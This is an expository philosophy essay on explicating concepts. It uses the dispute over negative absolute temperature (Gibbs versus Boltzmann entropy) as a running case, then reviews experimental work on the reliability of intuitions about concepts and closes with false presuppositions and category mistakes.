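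Bridgman had reason to be cautious. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book of that name by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120 degrees Fahrenheit while travelling in Siberia between 1733 and 1743. Gmelin was confident in the reading because he thought a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not mislead him. The reading was wrong because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. Thomas Hutchins measured mercury's freezing point in 1781–82 by surrounding a mercury thermometer with more mercury. The outer mercury froze first, while he could still read the thermometer, at about −40 degrees. But this method assumed that mercury shrinks evenly all the way down to its freezing point. Claude Pouillet made a better check in 1837 by measuring the freezing point electrically. He got −40.5 degrees Celsius,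 and the readings of six alcohol thermometers were within half a degree of his result.

Chang's reply to Bridgman uses Wedgwood's pyrometer, which measured the heat of his kilns by the shrinkage of pieces of clay. Wedgwood's scale started at red heat and at first had no connection with Fahrenheit's. He later connected the two through the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. If a concept were only a set of operations, his scale would have been complete without this connection, and he would have had no reason to make it. Chang infers that people already believed in a single property that continued from everyday temperatures into the kiln, so they had extended the concept before they had an instrument that could measure it there. They based this belief on rough knowledge of causes and effects, such as that a fire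 hot enough to melt copper will also melt lead.

Wedgwood's conversion was very inaccurate. He equated one of his degrees with 130 degrees Fahrenheit, which put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F (it is about 1,763°F) and that of cast iron at 17,977°F (it is below 2,200°F). His critics used other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum, the amount of ice a hot object melted, or the time it took to cool. Each method relied on an unproven assumption, for example that platinum expands evenly. Their results for silver ranged from 1,000°F to 2,233°F, but even the highest was less than half of Wedgwood's. Chang argues that no single rival method was better established than the clay, and that their main strength was their agreement. Because several methods could share an error, he presents agreement as a guide for building up a concept rather than as a proof.

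Chang draws two tests from this history. Under conformity, a new standard must respect whatever meaning the concept already has in the new range. Under overlap, it must agree with the old standard wherever both apply. Bridgman was right that a concept does not extend automatically, but scientists can use these tests to extend one without defining a new concept under a new name.

### Two definitions of entropy

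The dispute over negative temperature shows how much can depend on conformity when two definitions both pass the test of overlap. Temperature depends on the slope of entropy against energy, but physicists have two definitions of entropy. The usual one, the Boltzmann entropy, is k times the logarithm of the number of states at energy E (strictly, in a narrow band around E). The Gibbs entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of states at energy E or below.

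Consider again four particles that can each have energy 0 or e:

| Particles excited | States at this energy | Boltzmann entropy | States at or below this energy | Gibbs entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39k | 5 | 1.61k |
| 2 | 6 | 1.79k | 11 | 2.40k |
| 3 | 4 | 1.39k | 15 | 2.71k |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 2.77k |

Exciting a third particle lowers the Boltzmann entropy by 0.41k, which gives a temperature of about −2.5 in units of e/k. The same step raises the Gibbs entropy by 0.31k, which gives a temperature of about 3.2. For the last step, the Boltzmann temperature is −0.7 and the Gibbs temperature is 15.5. The Gibbs temperature can never be negative because the Gibbs entropy is based on a running total of states, which cannot fall as energy rises.

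For ordinary matter, the Gibbs and Boltzmann definitions of temperature give almost the same value. The number of states grows so steeply with energy that nearly all the states at or below an energy E are very close to E. In an ideal gas of 100 atoms, the total energy is 150 times kT with the Gibbs temperature and 149 times kT with the Boltzmann temperature. With as many atoms as there are in a cup of tea, the difference would be too small to measure. We therefore cannot rely on two centuries of experience with thermometers to choose a definition for a system whose energy has an upper limit.

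### The argument for the Gibbs entropy

Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* that only the Gibbs entropy is consistent with the rest of thermodynamics. Entropy is supposed to obey the relation

dS = (1/T) dE + (p/T) dV

where p is pressure and V is volume. The pressure calculated from the entropy must therefore equal the pressure that the system really exerts. Dunkel and Hilbert proved that the Gibbs entropy passes this test for isolated systems of any size. The Boltzmann entropy can fail it in small ones.

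Their clearest example is one quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length L. Its possible energies are E = an²/L², where a is a constant and n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Shortening the box raises the energy, so the particle pushes outwards with a force of 2E/L. There are n = L√(E/a) states at or below E. The slope of k ln n gives a Gibbs temperature of 2E/k, and the formula for pressure then gives the correct force. But the states get further apart as the energy rises, so there are fewer of them in each band of energy. The Boltzmann temperature is therefore −2E/k, and the force comes out as −2E/L, as though the particle were pulling the walls inwards. A second problem for the Boltzmann definition is that it gives a negative temperature to a system whose energy has no upper limit.

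Dunkel and Hilbert accepted the data from the potassium experiment by Braun's group, but argued that the group had measured the Boltzmann temperature by fitting a curve to the energies of single atoms. In their view, the absolute temperature of the whole gas was the Gibbs temperature, which was positive. They also thought it strange to give negative temperatures to systems that everyone agrees are hotter than those with positive ones. The Gibbs temperature avoids this in our example, where it rises with every particle excited.

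### Why equal Gibbs temperatures do not mean equilibrium

Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, point out that Gibbs did not expect thermodynamics to apply to systems with only a few moving parts. For large systems, they prove that the Boltzmann entropy also passes Dunkel and Hilbert's test of consistency. So although the particle in a box is a good reason not to talk about the Boltzmann temperature of one particle, it doesn't justify rejecting negative temperatures in a crystal.

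Their main objection is that the Gibbs temperature fails a more basic requirement, that two bodies in thermal equilibrium have the same temperature. An isolated pair of bodies is equally likely to be in any of the joint states at its total energy, so it will almost certainly settle at the division of energy with the most joint states. The number of joint states is the product of the two bodies' numbers of states. It is greatest when the logarithms of those two numbers have equal slopes with respect to energy, which means that the Boltzmann temperatures are equal. States with less total energy don't affect this result, because an isolated system is never in them.

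Heat can flow between two systems that have the same Gibbs temperature. Suppose that 75 out of 100 two-level particles are excited. In units of e/k, their Boltzmann temperature is about −0.91 and their Gibbs temperature is about 5 million. We put them in contact with an ordinary gas at the same Gibbs temperature. If the particles give one unit of energy to the gas, the number of ways to arrange them is multiplied by 75/26, or about 2.9, and the number of states of the gas also rises very slightly. The number of joint states almost triples, so heat flows into the gas.

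The Gibbs temperature also depends on the size of the sample. With 200 particles, 150 of them excited, it rises from 5 million to about 3.5 trillion, although the proportion of excited particles is the same. Treating two identical samples as one would thus raise their Gibbs temperature by a factor of hundreds of thousands, while their Boltzmann temperature would still be −0.91.

Dunkel and Hilbert replied to their critics and, with Peter Hänggi, argued that only the Gibbs entropy satisfies the zeroth, first and second laws of thermodynamics. Frenkel and Warren had accused the Gibbs entropy of breaking the zeroth law, which concerns equilibrium. Baldovin and colleagues review the exchange and favor the Boltzmann entropy. They note that for magnets like those in the lithium fluoride crystal, this entropy also satisfies the consistency condition.

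A numerical test in *Comparative Microscopic Study of Entropies and their Production* (2024) supports Frenkel and Warren. It simulated an ordinary system in contact with one at a negative Boltzmann temperature. The Boltzmann temperatures moved towards a common value, while the Gibbs temperatures, which happened to start equal, moved apart. The small size of the systems did not seem to explain this. The total Gibbs entropy also violated the second law. *The Gibbs "volume" entropy is incorrect* (2015) also argues against the Gibbs entropy, because it does not always correctly predict how systems will share their energy when the number of states first rises and then falls with energy. The paper proposes a third definition, which also allows negative temperatures.

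Some objections to negative temperature do not depend on the Gibbs entropy. *Steady-state Quantum Thermodynamics with Synthetic Negative Temperatures* (2023) describes Schöpf's objection that no system can pass from a positive temperature through infinity to a negative one without exchanging heat. Frenkel and Warren agree that a system cannot do this at constant entropy, because entropy is at its maximum at infinite temperature. But an experimenter can avoid infinite temperature by swapping the two energy levels, which is roughly what reversing the field did to the lithium nuclei.

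Another critic, Struchtrup, regards negative temperatures as a feature of systems out of equilibrium. This is partly a factual claim about stability, and the potassium experiment counts against it, since the negative-temperature gas kept its order about as long as the comparison gas. Contact with ordinary matter would have destroyed the negative temperature, but the equilibrium of ordinary systems, such as a cup of tea, also depends on their surroundings.

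Bauer still refers to a "vivid debate" in 2026, though he accepts negative temperatures himself. The Gibbs entropy also remains in use. In *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems*, Kobashi (2026) uses it to work out how quickly an isolated system can change, because it obeys the right relation between energy and pressure and, under certain conditions, never falls. One condition is that no higher-energy state is initially more likely than a lower-energy one. This excludes the disputed systems, in which higher-energy states are more likely. Kobashi also warns that whether the Gibbs temperature is a valid temperature depends on the questions about negative temperatures and thermal equilibrium.

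### Which part is a choice

Both sides agree that all the states of an isolated system at its energy are equally likely. They should therefore make the same predictions about where the atoms go and which way heat flows, if they calculate them from the states and not from a disputed temperature. The Gibbs entropy gives the correct pressure for a single particle in a box, and Boltzmann temperatures become equal when large bodies reach equilibrium. These are matters of fact or proof, so the remaining choice is which quantity to call the absolute temperature.

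Carnap's requirements give good reasons to choose the Boltzmann temperature, at least for large systems. Both definitions give up part of the ordinary concept. With the Boltzmann temperature, a higher number no longer always means a hotter object, while with the Gibbs temperature, objects at the same temperature may still exchange heat. The second loss is much worse, because a thermometer works by reaching the same temperature as whatever it touches, and the first is easy to repair by using the inverse temperature. Chang's test of conformity also favors the Boltzmann temperature, because the idea that heat flows from hotter to colder already clearly applies to the nuclei and the crystal around them.

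The definitions are about equally exact. Dunkel and Hilbert object that the Boltzmann entropy contains an arbitrary constant, but the constant doesn't affect the slope, so it doesn't affect the temperature. Someone who used the Gibbs temperature would need a separate rule for which way heat flows, though it might seem simpler because it is never negative.

Which temperature is more fruitful depends on the size of the system. The Boltzmann temperature appears in the laws of heat flow and in the formula for how particles spread over energy levels. Baldovin and colleagues also mention a phase transition at a negative temperature that the Gibbs approach could not describe. But the Gibbs temperature has exact theorems for small isolated systems, so a physicist studying one particle in a box has good reason to use it. Bridgman's advice to use separate names is sensible here, because the two quantities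 can have different values.

The choice of entropy affects whether the potassium gas is colder than absolute zero only if "colder" means having a numerically lower temperature. In that sense, the gas is colder than absolute zero by its Boltzmann temperature but not by its Gibbs temperature.

### Does explication change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. One of his examples was the question of whether water that feels warm to one person and cold to another is really neither. A thermometer gives the water a single temperature, but someone puzzled by that question may still be puzzled after reading it.

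Carnap answered Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for others. He said that when a bacteriologist uses a special instrument to cut thin slices, nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher defends explication but finds this reply unconvincing, because the bacteriologist was never interested in the pocketknife, while Strawson's philosopher is interested in the ordinary concept.

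Carnap's own work contains a better reply. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Rain in Paris seems to confirm the statement "it is raining in Paris and the moon is made of cheese", because it makes half of the statement certain and so makes the whole more likely. Evidence that confirms a statement also seems to confirm whatever follows from it. Rain in Paris would then confirm that the moon is made of cheese. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that plausible assumptions about confirmation imply that every statement confirms every other.

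Carnap separated two concepts of confirmation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the first sense if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before, and in the second if it makes the hypothesis highly probable. The rain confirms the statement about Paris and the moon only in the first sense, but the principle that evidence also confirms whatever follows from a hypothesis it confirms holds only in the second. The argument looked right because "confirms" can mean either. By explaining both the error and its appeal, the distinction answers the original puzzle in its original words.

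Strawson also objected that to show that new concepts help with an old puzzle, a philosopher has to explain how they relate to the old ones. If she understands the old ones well enough to do that, it is unclear why she needs the new ones. A careful English speaker could perhaps have noticed the two senses of "confirm" without probability theory. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap admitted that he had failed to keep the two apart in parts of his own first edition, so exact definitions seem to help even people who know the distinction.

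Strawson's objection is also much weaker when the old concept doesn't settle the case. A philosopher could describe perfectly how people use "colder" and still not know whether to apply it to a gas with a negative temperature, because those people have never had to decide.

Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering have given more general answers. Sally Haslanger asked in 2000 what we want the concepts of gender and race to do, and proposed definitions that would help people identify and fight injustice. She defined women partly by their subordinate social position, knowing that few people would say they meant this by the word. On her approach, a new concept can still be about the same subject as the old one if it serves the purposes that make the old one worth having. Brun would call this conceptual re-engineering but not explication, a term he reserves for work with theoretical purposes.

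In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen doubts that concepts have purposes definite enough to settle when the subject has changed. He argues instead that people can talk about the same subject even if their words differ somewhat in meaning. Temperature seems to support him. Gmelin and Kelvin would have defined it quite differently, but we can still say Gmelin was wrong about the temperature in Siberia. Cappelen also thinks we have little control over what our words mean. The astronomers could vote on a definition of "planet" but not make everyone else use it.

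Haslanger's approach seems more useful for deciding how to answer a particular person, because it takes into account why that person is asking. If a physicist asks whether anything is colder than absolute zero because she hopes to cool a sample further, telling her about the potassium gas changes the subject, because the gas would heat her sample even though its temperature is below absolute zero.

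## How far can intuitions about concepts be trusted?

Conceptual analysis relies on intuitive verdicts about cases. Most readers of Gettier, for example, decide at once that Smith's belief, which is true only by luck, is not knowledge. People have no such ready intuition about whether a gas at a negative absolute temperature is cold. Critics of the method object that many concepts may have no definition to find, that verdicts may depend on who is asked and the order in which they consider the cases, and that people can understand a word without knowing what it refers to.

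### Concepts without definitions

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that all games have anything in common. Chess and football have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses takes almost no skill, unlike tennis. He compared games to a family in which some members share a nose and others a way of walking, but no feature is common to all. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, represent this pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each item shares a letter with the next but the first and last have none in common.

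The philosopher Bernard Suits replied in 1978 that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she agrees to use a club. This definition covers more games than Wittgenstein would have expected, but it seems to leave out ring-a-ring-a-roses, which has no obstacle. Suits therefore has to overrule some ordinary uses of "game" to keep his definition.

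Rosch and Mervis looked for common features by experiment. They took 20 items from each of six categories, such as furniture and vehicles, and asked each of 400 psychology students to list the attributes of one item from every category, allowing a minute and a half per item. An attribute was worth one point for each item in the category that had it, and an item's "family resemblance" score was the sum of its attributes' points. A chair would score highly if most other furniture shared its attributes. Rosch and Mervis compared this ranking with earlier ratings of how well each item fitted people's idea of the category.

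| Category | Rank correlation of family resemblance with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Even a shared attribute could be useless for a definition, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

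When Rosch and Mervis explained these results, people generally insisted that the items must have many attributes in common, although they could not name one without a counterexample. The last two columns of the table suggest that they insisted on this because someone who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars, trucks and buses, which have a lot in common, and not of elevators and skates. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that a familiar word must have a definition.

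But the students wrote down whatever came to mind, so they could easily have missed a condition that is abstract or hard to put into words. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent such a condition.

According to *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999), the philosopher Stephen Stich thought that psychologists' models of concepts undermine conceptual analysis. But *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) showed that typicality ratings cannot settle whether a concept has a definition. Armstrong and her colleagues repeated two of Rosch's experiments and added concepts that plainly have definitions, such as "odd number". People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, with 3 ahead of 447, and were quicker to confirm that the better examples were odd. In a third experiment, participants first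 judged that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but they still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

To explain this, the three psychologists suggested that people have both a core concept and a quick procedure for recognising examples. Grey hair helps people to spot a grandmother, but a grandmother is the mother of a parent, whatever her hair colour. How typical an example seems may depend only on the recognition procedure. Armstrong and colleagues did not conclude that ordinary concepts have definitions, and they doubted that any list of features could describe concepts in general.

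The quick procedure also causes mistakes. Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, presumably because it begins with two odd digits, and that many do not classify shapes with three unequal sides as triangles. They made these errors without time pressure and even when they could state the rule correctly. A sizeable minority thought that 400 is more even than 798.

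The failure to find definitions therefore counts against analysts who promised them, but not against judgments about particular cases. On Chalmers's account, a person can know which things a concept applies to without having a definition. His account does require those judgments to be more than quick reactions to typical features, and Lupyan's results show that even competent people can confuse the two.

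### Do people share the Gettier intuition?

Gettier did not ask anyone outside philosophy whether Smith had knowledge. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that much of the theory of knowledge would be seriously undermined if intuitions varied between groups of people. A theory built on the intuitions of Western philosophers might describe only how people like them think.

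Undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey judged several cases. They also reported whether they were of Western, East Asian or Indian subcontinental descent, according to *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007), a course handout. In one case, Jill has driven a Buick for years, so her friend Bob believes that she drives an American car. He does not know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car.

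About 26 per cent of the Western students chose "really knows", compared with 57 per cent of the East Asian students and 61 per cent of the South Asian students. The last two groups had only 23 members each, so if five or six students in either group had answered differently, most of its gap with the Western students would have disappeared.

Later researchers did not find the gap again. Kim and Yuan (2015) saw no evidence of a cross-cultural difference in the Buick case, according to FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Another attempt from the same year, with two samples recruited online and two in person, also failed to reproduce the original results.

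In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. The Indian Philosophy Blog's *“Gettier” Intuition Across Cultures* (2015) gives the total as 521 people, who read two Gettier cases. In one, a man worried about his missing wife telephones a hospital, which tells him that it has admitted a woman with her name. The patient is a stranger, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital, so he has a justified true belief that she is in hospital. In all four countries, people tended to deny that he knows this. The group suggested that the intuition may reflect something innate, and later extended the research to 24 sites in 23 countries. Stich, who had helped to start the controversy, thus helped to produce the best evidence against his original result.

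This agreement does not extend to every kind of Gettier case. Suppose a man leaves his watch on a table, and while he is in the shower a burglar swaps it for another watch. Many people outside philosophy are willing to say he still knows there is a watch on the table. They are less willing if his evidence was misleading from the start, for example if what he saw on the table was only a picture of a watch. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey ran three experiments on this contrast in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, and not all of their results fit the idea that the effect is the same in India and the United States.

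Researchers still disagree about how much philosophical intuitions in general vary between demographic groups. Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, cited 30 studies in which a surprising pattern found in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery replied in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*. They count 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences, as quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes. Knobe objects that many of these studies compare people with different personalities or styles of thinking rather than different cultures, ages or genders. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he adds that a study's central finding usually appears in every group, even when the groups differ significantly.

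Both sides can be right about the data. If 80 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of another deny that Bob knows, the groups differ, but most people in each give the same verdict. Knobe's evidence is enough to answer the claim that only some cultures share Gettier's verdict. It does not settle how a philosopher should treat the 35 per cent who disagree with her, who may belong to her own community and speak her language.

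### The order of the cases

The same person may also answer differently depending on what she has just read. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested this in 2008 with a case that the philosopher Keith Lehrer had invented. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he always judges the temperature correctly, but he is unaware of this ability. One day he correctly believes that his room is 71 degrees. Participants had to say whether he knows it.

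About 220 undergraduates rated their agreement that he does. Charles's case was the same each time, but they agreed more if they had just read about someone who makes a lucky guess about a coin, and less if they had just read about a chemist who clearly knows what she is talking about. Charles looks well informed compared with the guesser, but like someone with a strange feeling compared with the chemist.

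Jennifer Wright found in 2010 that the order of the cases affected people's verdicts about Charles but not about the clear cases. People were also more confident about the verdicts that stayed the same, so they seem to have some sense of which of their intuitions are unstable. Adrian Ziółkowski later repeated the original experiment and did not find the order effect.

Training does not seem to remove order effects where they occur. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked more than 300 professional philosophers about moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. The order of the dilemmas influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as it influenced other people's. This weakens the proposal to defend the method of cases by consulting only experts, although expertise about morality may differ from expertise about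 knowledge.

Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reviewed two decades of research and concluded that situation, like demographic group, affects intuitions less than early studies suggested. But stable intuitions can contradict one another, so stability alone doesn't show that they can be trusted. For example, many people blame a drunk driver who kills a child much more than one who gets home safely, and also believe that luck should make no difference to blame.

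### When the world fixes what a word refers to

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam raised a different problem in the 1970s. Even if everyone agreed about every case, they could all be wrong, because what a word refers to depends partly on the world.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued that people identify heat by the sensation it causes, but that "heat" refers to whatever causes the sensation, which he took to be the motion of molecules. If our nerves were different and fire made us feel cold, the fire would still be hot.

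Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. A traveller from Earth in 1750 would have called it water. Putnam held that she would have been wrong, because "water" refers to the liquid in our own rivers and to anything with the same nature, even though no chemist of the time could have told her so. Putnam also could not tell an elm from a beech, so his intuitions about which trees are elms would have been worthless. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he relied on other people who could tell the difference.

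Jackson accepts the verdict about Twin Earth but regards it as support for conceptual analysis. Putnam reached it by describing a case, without doing any chemistry, and his readers agreed. This suggests that they already knew how the reference of "water" depends on what fills our own rivers. Water would be XYZ if XYZ turned out to fill them, but if H₂O does, then XYZ on another planet is not water.

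Jackson's reply works only if people agree about how a word's reference depends on the world, and they don't always. Kripke imagined that Kurt Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. He thought it obvious that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief, even when used by someone whose only belief about Gödel was that he had proved the theorem. Machery, Stich and two colleagues reported in 2004 that American students gave Kripke's answer to such cases slightly more than half the time, and students in Hong Kong about a third of the time. Several later studies found a similar difference, so this result has held up better than the one about the Buick. But it concerns people's names, and intuitions about "water" or "heat" might be more uniform.

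The example of heat also shows that the facts don't always settle what a word refers to. Molecular motion is a good account of what makes soup hot, but the nuclei in the lithium fluoride crystal had a temperature of their own even though they stayed in place. People learned "hot" from fires and soup, in which fast molecules and a tendency to give up heat always go together, so those examples don't determine which one the word refers to. Physicists had to choose, and they chose the tendency to give up heat, which predicts how heat flows.

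### Quine on truths of meaning

Jackson assumes that some sentences are true because of what their words mean. W. V. O. Quine attacked this assumption in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Philosophers call a sentence such as "all bachelors are unmarried" analytic if it is true by virtue of meaning alone. One could explain this by saying that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, but then one has to explain what makes two expressions synonyms. It is not enough that they apply to the same things. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but "animal with a heart" does not mean "animal with kidneys". One could require that they *necessarily* apply to the same things, but Quine thought that this kind of necessity made sense only to someone who already understood "analytic", which would make the explanation circular.

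He also argued that scientists test their beliefs together, not one at a time. When an observation contradicts a theory, they can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, and they can give up any belief, including one that seemed true by definition. "The hotter of two bodies has the higher temperature" would once have been an excellent example of such a belief, but most physicists now reject it for bodies at negative temperatures.

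H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people can use a distinction reliably without being able to define it. We would not believe a neighbour who said that his three-year-old understood Russell's theory of types, but if he said that the child was an adult, we would wonder what he meant. They also argued that someone who gives up a statement that is true by virtue of meaning has changed the meaning of a word. This argument is hard to apply to the physicists, who kept most of what they had said about heat and dropped one part. It seems arbitrary to insist either that they changed the concept or that they corrected a belief about the same thing.

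Timothy Williamson defends the method of cases without defending truths of meaning. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he describes a man who believes that "every F is a G" is false unless there are some Fs. A conspiracy theory has also convinced the man that foxes do not exist, so he denies that every vixen is a female fox. He is wrong, but he fully understands the words and can discuss vixens with anyone. Understanding a word therefore does not require accepting any particular sentence that contains it.

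Williamson argues that philosophers do not need such sentences. To judge that Smith lacks knowledge, they imagine the situation and apply the concept of knowledge to it, using the same skill they use to judge whether a colleague knows when the train leaves. He sees no special faculty of intuition at work that could be distrusted. A critic who rejected all such judgements would also have to reject ordinary ones, including those psychologists make when running experiments.

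This is a good answer to a critic who distrusts every application of a concept, but Machery's criticism is narrower. In his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he points out that philosophers choose unusual cases, often ones that separate features that go together in everyday life. A skill that works well for train times may work badly on such cases, just as people who judge distances well on land often misjudge them at sea.

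### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

There is strong evidence that people apply concepts consistently to clear cases. *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, an online essay, quotes a summary of an experiment by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, who asked people twice, some weeks apart, whether various things belonged to various categories. People changed their minds about 22 per cent of the intermediate items, such as whether an olive is a fruit, but about fewer than 3 per cent of the clear ones. Wright's results for knowledge fit this pattern. Competent speakers can therefore usually rely on their intuitions about familiar cases, provided that they take enough care, for example by looking at the last digit of 798 when judging whether it is even.

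Strangeness alone may not make intuition fail. Gettier's stories are contrived, yet people in many countries agree about them. One explanation is that people are familiar with being right by luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. The case of Charles and his rewired brain is less familiar, because people who are always right about something generally know that they are good at it. Even a case with ordinary details is likely to mislead intuition if it separates features that always went together when people learned the concept. Negative temperature separates a lower number on the temperature scale from a tendency to take in heat, and people either have no intuition about it or have a wrong one.

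The experiments fit this explanation but do not establish it. They mostly measure whether people agree with each other and with their own earlier answers, and people can agree on a mistake. Finding out whether an intuition is correct requires some other way to check it. We can check intuitions about odd numbers with arithmetic, and thermometers showed that touch is unreliable even about lukewarm water, but no instrument detects knowledge. If everyone who understands the word agrees that Smith does not know, that is very good evidence about what people mean by "knowledge", but much weaker evidence about anything further, such as whether knowledge is worth more than a belief that is true by luck.

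## How can one tell whether a question rests on a meaningful concept?

People can agree about what every word in a question means and still have no good way to answer it. An example is "Is the present King of France bald?" People know what a king is and, apart from a few borderline cases, who is bald. But France has had no king since 1848, so neither "yes" nor "no" seems right.

### False presuppositions

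Russell (1905) noted in *On Denoting* that "the present King of France is bald" seems to break the law of logic that either a statement or its denial must be true. France has no king, so he would not appear in a list of all the things that are bald or in a list of all the things that are not.

Russell held that "the present King of France is bald" is false, because on his analysis it claims, among other things, that there is such a king. "The present King of France is not bald" has two readings. It is false if it means that France has a king who is not bald, but true if it means only that France does not have a bald king. The second reading is enough to satisfy the law of excluded middle, which requires that either a statement or its negation be true.

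Russell illustrates this kind of ambiguity with a joke about a touchy yacht owner. A guest said, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is," and the owner replied that it was not larger than it is. The guest meant that the yacht was smaller than he had expected, but the owner took him to have believed that the yacht was larger than itself.

P. F. Strawson rejected Russell's verdict in 1950. He held that someone who says the King of France is bald takes for granted, or presupposes, that there is a king, rather than asserting it. *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* quotes his remark that, since there is no king, the question of whether the statement is true or false "simply doesn't arise". A University of Washington handout quotes his further point that people, rather than the expressions they use, refer to things. In 1700, a speaker could have used "the King of France" to refer to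 Louis XIV.

Ordinary judgements do not clearly support either side. According to *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, "the King of France is bald" strikes people as impossible to evaluate, while "the King of France is behind that door" seems plainly false. One explanation is that the second statement is wrong in another way too, which anyone can discover by opening the door.

In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) replied to Strawson that whether to say "false" or "neither true nor false" is "a purely verbal question". He found it more convenient to define "false" so that every meaningful statement is either true or false. He imagined a country that bars from public office anyone who considers it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. An atheist who used Strawson's theory to say he did not consider this false would seem rather shifty.

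Both sides can use the definition of presupposition from Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's 1976 work on the logic of questions. A question presupposes a statement if and only if the question cannot have a true answer unless the statement is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* explains. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. "Jimmy Carter was" and "Gerald Ford was" are both direct answers, although only the first is correct. Someone who denies the presupposition gives a corrective answer. If Alice asks whether there was a quorum at the meeting, "yes" and "no" are direct answers, while "the meeting did not take place" is corrective.

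By this definition, whether the question about the king presupposes that he exists depends on what "no" means. If it means only that France does not have a bald king, then "no" is true and the question does not presuppose a king. If it means that the king has hair, then neither "yes" nor "no" can be true without a king, so the question presupposes one. In both cases it is more helpful to say that France has no king, because someone who hears only "no" may conclude that France has a king with hair. Someone who asks how far below absolute zero a refrigerator can cool helium also needs a corrective answer, since no refrigerator can cool it even to absolute zero.

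### Category mistakes

People can also be wrong about what kind of thing they are asking about. In *Descartes’ myth*, Ryle (1949) imagines a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the University is. He has already seen it, because the University is just the way all these places work together, but he expects one more institution of the same kind. Ryle calls this a category mistake. A child makes a similar one if she watches a division's battalions and squadrons march past and then asks when the division is coming.

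The visitor and the child do not yet know how to use the words. Ryle was more interested in people who use a concept well in familiar situations but go wrong when they think abstractly. John Doe, for example, may talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer but be unable to say why he never meets him in the street. As long as he thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will imagine him as an elusive, ghostly person.

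Ryle thought that Descartes made this mistake about the mind, by treating it as a second thing inside the body that works by non-mechanical causes. Someone who buys a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove does not buy a pair of gloves as well, and Ryle thought it equally absurd to say there are both bodies and minds. The comparison is less convincing than the one about Oxford. Anyone can work out the average tax bill from real people's tax returns, but philosophers have no agreed way to restate claims about minds as claims about something else. Ryle's examples therefore only explain what kind of error it would be to think the mind is a separate thing, and he still has to show that it isn't one.

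Most philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s held that category mistakes such as "the number two is green" are meaningless. This view is probably too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* discusses the sentence "The thing I am thinking about is green", which is normal if the speaker is thinking about a pen, but a category mistake if she is thinking about the number two. The sentence means the same thing in both cases. We also understand what it would be for Jane to dream that her toothbrush is pregnant. Quine attributed the charge of meaninglessness to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

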